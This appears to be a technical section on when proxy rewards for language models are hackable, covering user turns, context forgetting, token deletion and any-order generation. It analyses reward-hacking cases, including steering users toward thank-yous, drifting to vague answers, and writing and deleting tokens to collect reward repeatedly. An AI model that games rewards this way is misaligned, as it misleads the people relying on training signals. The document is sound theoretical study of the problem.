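When a user or a tool writes part of the text, the impossibility theorem still holds, but the occupancy polytope is no longer a simplex, and the results on orderings and simplifications become nontrivial again. More of the theory fails when the model can't see its earlier tokens. It then can't reproduce every mixture of its policies, and two rewards can be equivalent without being scaled and shifted copies of each other. If several paths lead to the same text, as when a model can delete tokens, the theory changes mainly for rewards that depend on the path.

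### One reply from a user

Suppose the model says a or b, a user replies u or v with equal chance, and the model answers c or d. The possible conversations still form a prefix tree, with eight complete transcripts, but the policy controls only the first and third tokens. A deterministic plan consists of an opening and an answer to each possible reply, such as "say a, then answer c to u and d to v". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such plans.

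If the policy could produce any distribution over the eight transcripts, the polytope would have seven dimensions. The user's even choice imposes two equations:

P(auc) + P(aud) = P(avc) + P(avd)

P(buc) + P(bud) = P(bvc) + P(bvd)

This leaves five dimensions, one for each prefix where the model chooses between two tokens (the root, au, av, bu and bv). The polytope has eight corners, one for each plan, so it is not a simplex, which would have six corners in five dimensions.

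The extra corners come from plans that share an opening. An even mixture of "a, then always c" and "a, then always d" gives probability 1/4 to each of the four transcripts that begin with "a". An even mixture of "a, then c after u and d after v" and "a, then d after u and c after v" gives the same probabilities. Two different pairs of corners therefore have the same midpoint, which can't happen in a simplex.

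It is a coincidence that the numbers of transcripts and plans match. With more possible replies, the number of plans grows much faster.

| Possible replies | Transcripts | Distinct plans | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,048 | 21 |

### What the user's turn changes

The scatter-plot proof of the impossibility theorem only requires the set of achievable value pairs to be convex. The set is still convex when the model writes only part of the text, because the transcript contains everything that either side has written, so a stationary policy can reproduce any mixture of policies. Two non-trivial rewards are therefore unhackable over all policies only if J₂ = k · J₁ + constant, with k > 0.

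This condition is looser for transcripts than it was for complete responses. The proxy return of a transcript must equal

k · (true return) + h(opening, reply)

where the average of h over the user's replies is the same for every opening. To see why, consider two policies that differ only in their answer after one opening and reply. The term h can't depend on that answer, or it would change the difference between their values. It can depend on the reply, because the model doesn't choose it. This is the S′-redistribution that had no effect when the model wrote every token.

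Suppose a proxy adds 1 point when the user replies with a thank-you (u) and subtracts 1 when the user replies with a complaint (v). If both replies are equally likely after either opening, the bonus averages zero and does no harm. But if the thank-you comes 80% of the time after b, the bonus averages 0.6 after b and still zero after a. If a is truly the better opening by 0.5 points, "always b" has the higher proxy value. Rewarding the user's reaction is safe here only if the model can't influence it.

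The other results change more. On a tree with eight responses and one author, rewards can produce all 40,320 strict orderings of the responses. In the conversation, they can produce only 4,224 strict orderings of the eight plans:

1. The four plans with the same opening satisfy an equation like the one for two prompts with two responses each, so only 8 of their 24 orders are possible.
2. The same equation makes the gap between the two worst of these plans equal to the gap between the two best.
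3. There are 70 ways to interleave the list for a with the list for b. In four of them, one list's bottom gap would have to be larger than the other's while its top gap is smaller, which contradicts step 2.
4. The total is therefore 8 × 8 × 66 = 4,224.

The simplification test also becomes informative again. Suppose the true reward is the share of user replies that the model answers with c. The plans then have three different values (1, 0.5 and 0), which would guarantee a non-trivial simplification on a single-author tree. Here no such simplification exists, because the differences between tied plans span four dimensions and the corrected test of Skalse and colleagues allows at most three, two fewer than the polytope's five. This also follows directly from the values of the plans. The average of the values of "always c" and "always d" must equal the value of the plans that use each answer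 once, so making any two of the three values equal makes them all equal.

Deterministic policies also lose some of their safety, because the user's randomness can replace the model's own. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a model can now answer A to u and C to v. This policy forms an inversion with "always B", just as a coin toss between A and C did.

These results hold even if the model can't see everything that affects the replies it receives, such as a user's unstated goal or a database that a tool consults. The relevant quantity is the probability of each reply given the transcript so far, averaged over the hidden facts. The model's policy doesn't affect this probability, because the model's tokens depend only on the transcript. If the return depends on the hidden facts, one can replace it with its average given the transcript. The theorems do assume that the reply probabilities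 stay fixed as the policy changes, which may fail if users adapt to a new model.

### Perfect recall and the sequence form

Game theorists call a rule that randomises separately at each decision a behavioural strategy, and a random draw from complete deterministic plans a mixed strategy. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) recounts Kuhn's 1953 proof that the two are equivalent in games with perfect recall, where a player never forgets earlier moves or observations. On a transcript tree, the earlier formula for mixing policies constructs the behavioural strategy explicitly. The weights in that formula depend only on the model's own tokens, because the policies being mixed all face the same user, and so the user's replies give no evidence about which policy was drawn.

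von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed a compact description called the sequence form. It replaces complete plans with sequences of a player's own choices, and its size grows linearly with the game tree instead of exponentially. In the conversation, let x(a) be the probability of the opening a, and let x(auc) be that probability times the probability of answering c after au. The constraints are

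x(a) + x(b) = 1

x(auc) + x(aud) = x(a)

x(avc) + x(avd) = x(a)

and two more like the last two for b. With ten possible replies, this requires 42 numbers, compared with 2,048 for a list of plan probabilities.

The user's reply probabilities enter the payoffs (*Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, 2026) and don't appear in the constraints. The transcript auc has probability ½ · x(auc). If the user said u 90% of the time, the ½ would change to 0.9, and the set of feasible x would stay the same.

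Polytopes of this kind are called treeplexes. *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2023) describes how to build them from two operations. The construction takes the convex hull of the options when the player chooses, and when someone else moves, it takes the product of what can follow each move. In the conversation, each opening leads to a square (two answers to u times two answers to v), and the choice of opening joins the two squares. A single-prompt tree uses only convex hulls, so it gives a simplex. A random prompt followed by one response gives a product of simplices.

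### Utterances and tokens

Training methods for conversations can treat each token or each utterance as an action. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) does both at once. In its high-level process, a state is the interaction so far and an action is a whole utterance, such as a search query on a shopping site. The low-level process writes that utterance token by token and, at the end, receives the high-level process's estimate of the total future reward.

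The two levels describe the same set of policies, so moving between them doesn't affect hackability, as with the bandit and token-level descriptions of a single response. The choice of level can still change how much time and data training takes. Zhou and colleagues report that one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task, and that their own method needed about a hundredth as much data as standard methods that train only on fresh conversations.

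Within one turn, value is linear in the distribution over utterances if the policy for later turns stays fixed, but the return vector for that turn depends on the later policy. Suppose the model opens with a or b and, in a later turn, answers c or d. After a, c is worth 3 and d is worth 0. After b, c is worth 2 and d is worth 1. The better opening is a if the model will answer c, and b if it will answer d. A turn-by-turn comparison of two rewards can therefore change as the model learns, even though both rewards stay the same.

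ArCHer estimates these changing returns with another trained network, the critic, which plays the role of the reward model in single-response training. The critic's errors act like errors in a proxy. Even if the task reward is exactly right, the tokens are trained on the critic's estimate, so the model can become more likely to produce an utterance whose return the critic overestimates. ArCHer keeps training the critic on new conversations, which can correct such an error once the model starts to use the utterance.

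### A model that forgets

If a program drops the earliest tokens when the context window fills up, the model must use the same next-token probabilities at every prefix with the same visible part. In game theory, prefixes that a player can't tell apart form an information set, and a player who forgets has imperfect recall. With imperfect recall, Kuhn's equivalence between mixed and behavioral strategies doesn't hold in general.

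An extreme case is a model that writes two tokens but sees neither its earlier token nor its position. It must use one probability p of writing a at both steps, so the responses aa, ab, ba and bb have probabilities

p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p), (1 − p)²

This is the one-parameter model of the previous section, but the restriction now comes from what the model can see, so it would remain in a network of any size. The model cannot produce an even mixture of aa and bb, because p = 0.5 gives each of the four responses probability 1/4. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes the same effect, in which averaging the action probabilities of two deterministic policies can introduce outcomes that neither could produce. In one of its examples, the new outcomes occur half the time and have a payoff of −10.

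On this set, "reward aa", which gives 1 for aa and 0 otherwise, has value p². "Count the a's" has returns (2, 1, 1, 0) for aa, ab, ba and bb, and value 2p. Both values rise with p, so the rewards are equivalent for this model, although neither return vector is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. A model with full memory could produce an inversion. Always writing ab gives a higher expected count than writing aa 30% of the time and bb otherwise (1 against 0.6), but a lower expected value of "reward aa" (0 against 0.3).

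Many other rewards are equivalent to counting here. The derivative of the value is linear in p, so it is enough to check its sign at p = 0 and p = 1. The value rises throughout exactly when aa has a higher return than bb and the average return of ab and ba is no lower than bb's and no higher than aa's. Within these limits, a proxy can differ from counting in any direction and remain safe, whereas with full memory it could differ only in scale and by an added constant.

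The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still holds in this case. If we treat the visible text as the state, the model has one state and two actions, and the theorem covers every reward that depends only on that state and the action. This includes "Count the a's" but not "Reward aa", because the reward for the second a depends on a token that the model can no longer see.

With less extreme forgetting, the missing distributions are easy to describe. Suppose a model writes three tokens and always knows its position but sees only the latest token. Its third token can't depend on the first once the second is known, so

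P(aaa) · P(bab) = P(aab) · P(baa)

An even mixture of aaa and bab violates this, because the left-hand side would be 1/4 and the right-hand side 0. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove a general version for memoryless policies that see only part of the state. The occupancy measures form a polytope, defined by linear constraints, when the policy sees the full state. Partial observation adds polynomial constraints, and the resulting set need not be convex.

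Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study how forgetting affects optimisation in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A policy's value is a polynomial in its action probabilities, and they show that any polynomial can arise this way. Because the value is a polynomial for every pattern of forgetting, the previous section's argument about analytic networks applies, so any two non-trivial rewards are either hackable or equivalent.

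Finding the best policy also becomes harder. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the tree, although the tree for text is enormous. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with imperfect recall, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. This holds for trees only four moves deep with two actions at each decision.

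The best policy may need to randomise if the model can visit the same information set twice in one run, which game theorists call absentmindedness. In their standard example, a driver should leave a road at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. In text form, a stands for driving on and b for exiting, and the return is 4 for ab, 1 for aa and 0 for anything that starts with b. A model that can't distinguish the two positions writes a with the same probability p at each, so its expected return is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. The best deterministic policy, "always a", scores 1, while a model with full memory would write ab and score 4.

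### Forgetting can make a proxy more harmful

Forgetting only removes policies, so it never makes a safe proxy hackable. But it can remove the policy that would have let training on the proxy also achieve a high true return. Suppose a user asks for u or v with equal chance, and the request drops out of the context window before the model answers. Answer c is ideal for u and useless for v, and d is the reverse. Answer e is a vague reply that fits both. An ideal answer has a true return and a proxy return of 1, a useless answer has 0 for both, and a vague answer has a true return of 0.4 but a proxy return of 0.9.

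A model that has access to the request can always give the ideal answer, which scores 1 under both the proxy and true rewards. A model without access to the request scores 0.5 under both if it always answers c or always answers d. If it always answers e, it scores 0.9 under the proxy reward but 0.4 under the true reward. Training this second model on the proxy therefore lowers its true reward, even though the proxy ranks all three answers to each request correctly.

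The earlier guarantee for tilting under a KL penalty doesn't apply, because it relied on tilting the answers to each prompt separately. A forgetful model must use the same distribution for both requests, so the penalised optimum tilts that distribution by the average proxy returns (0.5, 0.5 and 0.9). Their covariance with the average true returns (0.5, 0.5 and 0.4) is negative from the start.

A little memory can be enough to avoid the problem. Müller and Montúfar point out that a policy with finite memory can be modeled as a memoryless policy by adding the memory to the state. In text, the memory could be a note that stays in the window. If a one-word note records whether the user asked for u or v, the model can give the ideal answer again. A note of its first token would let the two-token model mix aa and bb evenly.

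### Deleting tokens

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) gives a language model a backspace action that removes the latest token. The state is the current text. When the model deletes a token, the software also rolls back its stored computations, so the model keeps no trace of the deletion. Without backspaces, the paper's occupancy formula matches the one derived earlier for a prefix tree, apart from a normalising factor of 1 − γ. Backspaces let the same text occur at several steps in one run.

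If a model can delete text, occupancies contain more information than the distribution of finished texts. Suppose a model writes *a* or *b*. After *a* it stops, and after *b* it either stops or deletes *b* and tries again. One policy writes each letter half the time and never deletes. Another writes *a* with probability 1/3 and *b* with probability 2/3, and deletes *b* half the time. Both finish with *a* in half of all runs, but the first writes *b* 0.5 times per run on average, and the second writes it once.

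If the reward depends only on the finished text and γ = 1, these differences don't matter. A model can produce any distribution of finished texts without deleting, so the impossibility theorem takes the same form as on the tree. If the reward is for individual tokens, the model may be able to collect it repeatedly by writing a token, deleting it and writing it again. The boat that circled to collect power-ups did much the same. A designer can prevent this by rewarding changes in a score for the current text, as in potential-based shaping, so that deleting a token takes away the reward for writing it.

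Backspacing also conflicts with greedy decoding. If a deterministic policy writes a token and then deletes it, it returns to the same text and repeats the same choices forever. It can only usefully delete tokens that someone else wrote. Cundy and Ermon tested this kind of correction by inserting wrong digits into a model's solutions to arithmetic problems. The model deleted the inserted digits in all four printed examples, but only two of its final answers are correct (three according to the caption).

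### Editing and writing in any order

Other ways of writing also let paths merge. A coding agent may see only the current version of a file, which many sequences of edits could have produced. If it sees a log of all its edits, each state again has one path, and the only difference from the usual prefix tree is that many leaves correspond to the same file. A model that fills blanks in any order can reach "the cat" by writing either word first. Masked diffusion models for text also start with blanks and fill in several at each step, often at randomly selected positions.

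The table shows which of the three properties of a prefix tree each arrangement keeps if we define the state as what the model can see.

| Arrangement | Deterministic transitions | One path to each state | State records the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or tool writes some tokens | no | yes | yes |
| Context window drops early tokens | yes | no | no |
| Backspace | yes | no | no |
| Editor sees only the current file | yes | no | no |
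| Editor sees a log of its edits | yes | yes | yes |
| Model fills blanks in any order | yes | no | no |
| Diffusion with random positions | no | no | no |

The backspace entry describes text generation. During training, Cundy and Ermon sometimes replace the chosen token with a random one to provide examples of deletion, which makes the transitions random too.

A model that fills in blanks never returns to an earlier state, but different paths can reach the same state, so the occupancy polytope is not a simplex. With three blanks and two possible tokens, there are eight finished texts and six orders in which to write each, which gives the polytope 48 corners. It has only 35 dimensions, while a simplex with 48 corners has 47. When two paths meet at a half-filled text and then separate, swapping their endings doesn't change their total occupancy. This restricts only rewards that depend on the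 order of writing, so a reward for the finished text can still rank the eight texts in any way.

Filling several blanks at once can restrict the model more. If the model draws the tokens of one step independently, it can't produce an even mixture of aa and bb when it fills two blanks together. The reachable distributions are then those of the two-parameter model in the previous section, which still had an inversion as large as any in the full simplex.

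The KL penalty also changes when a text can be written along several paths. The log-probability ratios of its tokens then add up to the log ratio of one path instead of the whole text, whose probability is a sum over all its paths. A ten-token text can have 10! = 3,628,800 paths. The KL divergence between distributions over paths is never smaller than the divergence between distributions over finished texts. It can be infinite even when the finished texts have identical distributions, for example if one model always writes from left to right and the other always writes from right to left. A penalty on each step therefore still limits how far the finished texts can move from those of the reference policy, but it also penalises harmless changes in the order of writing.
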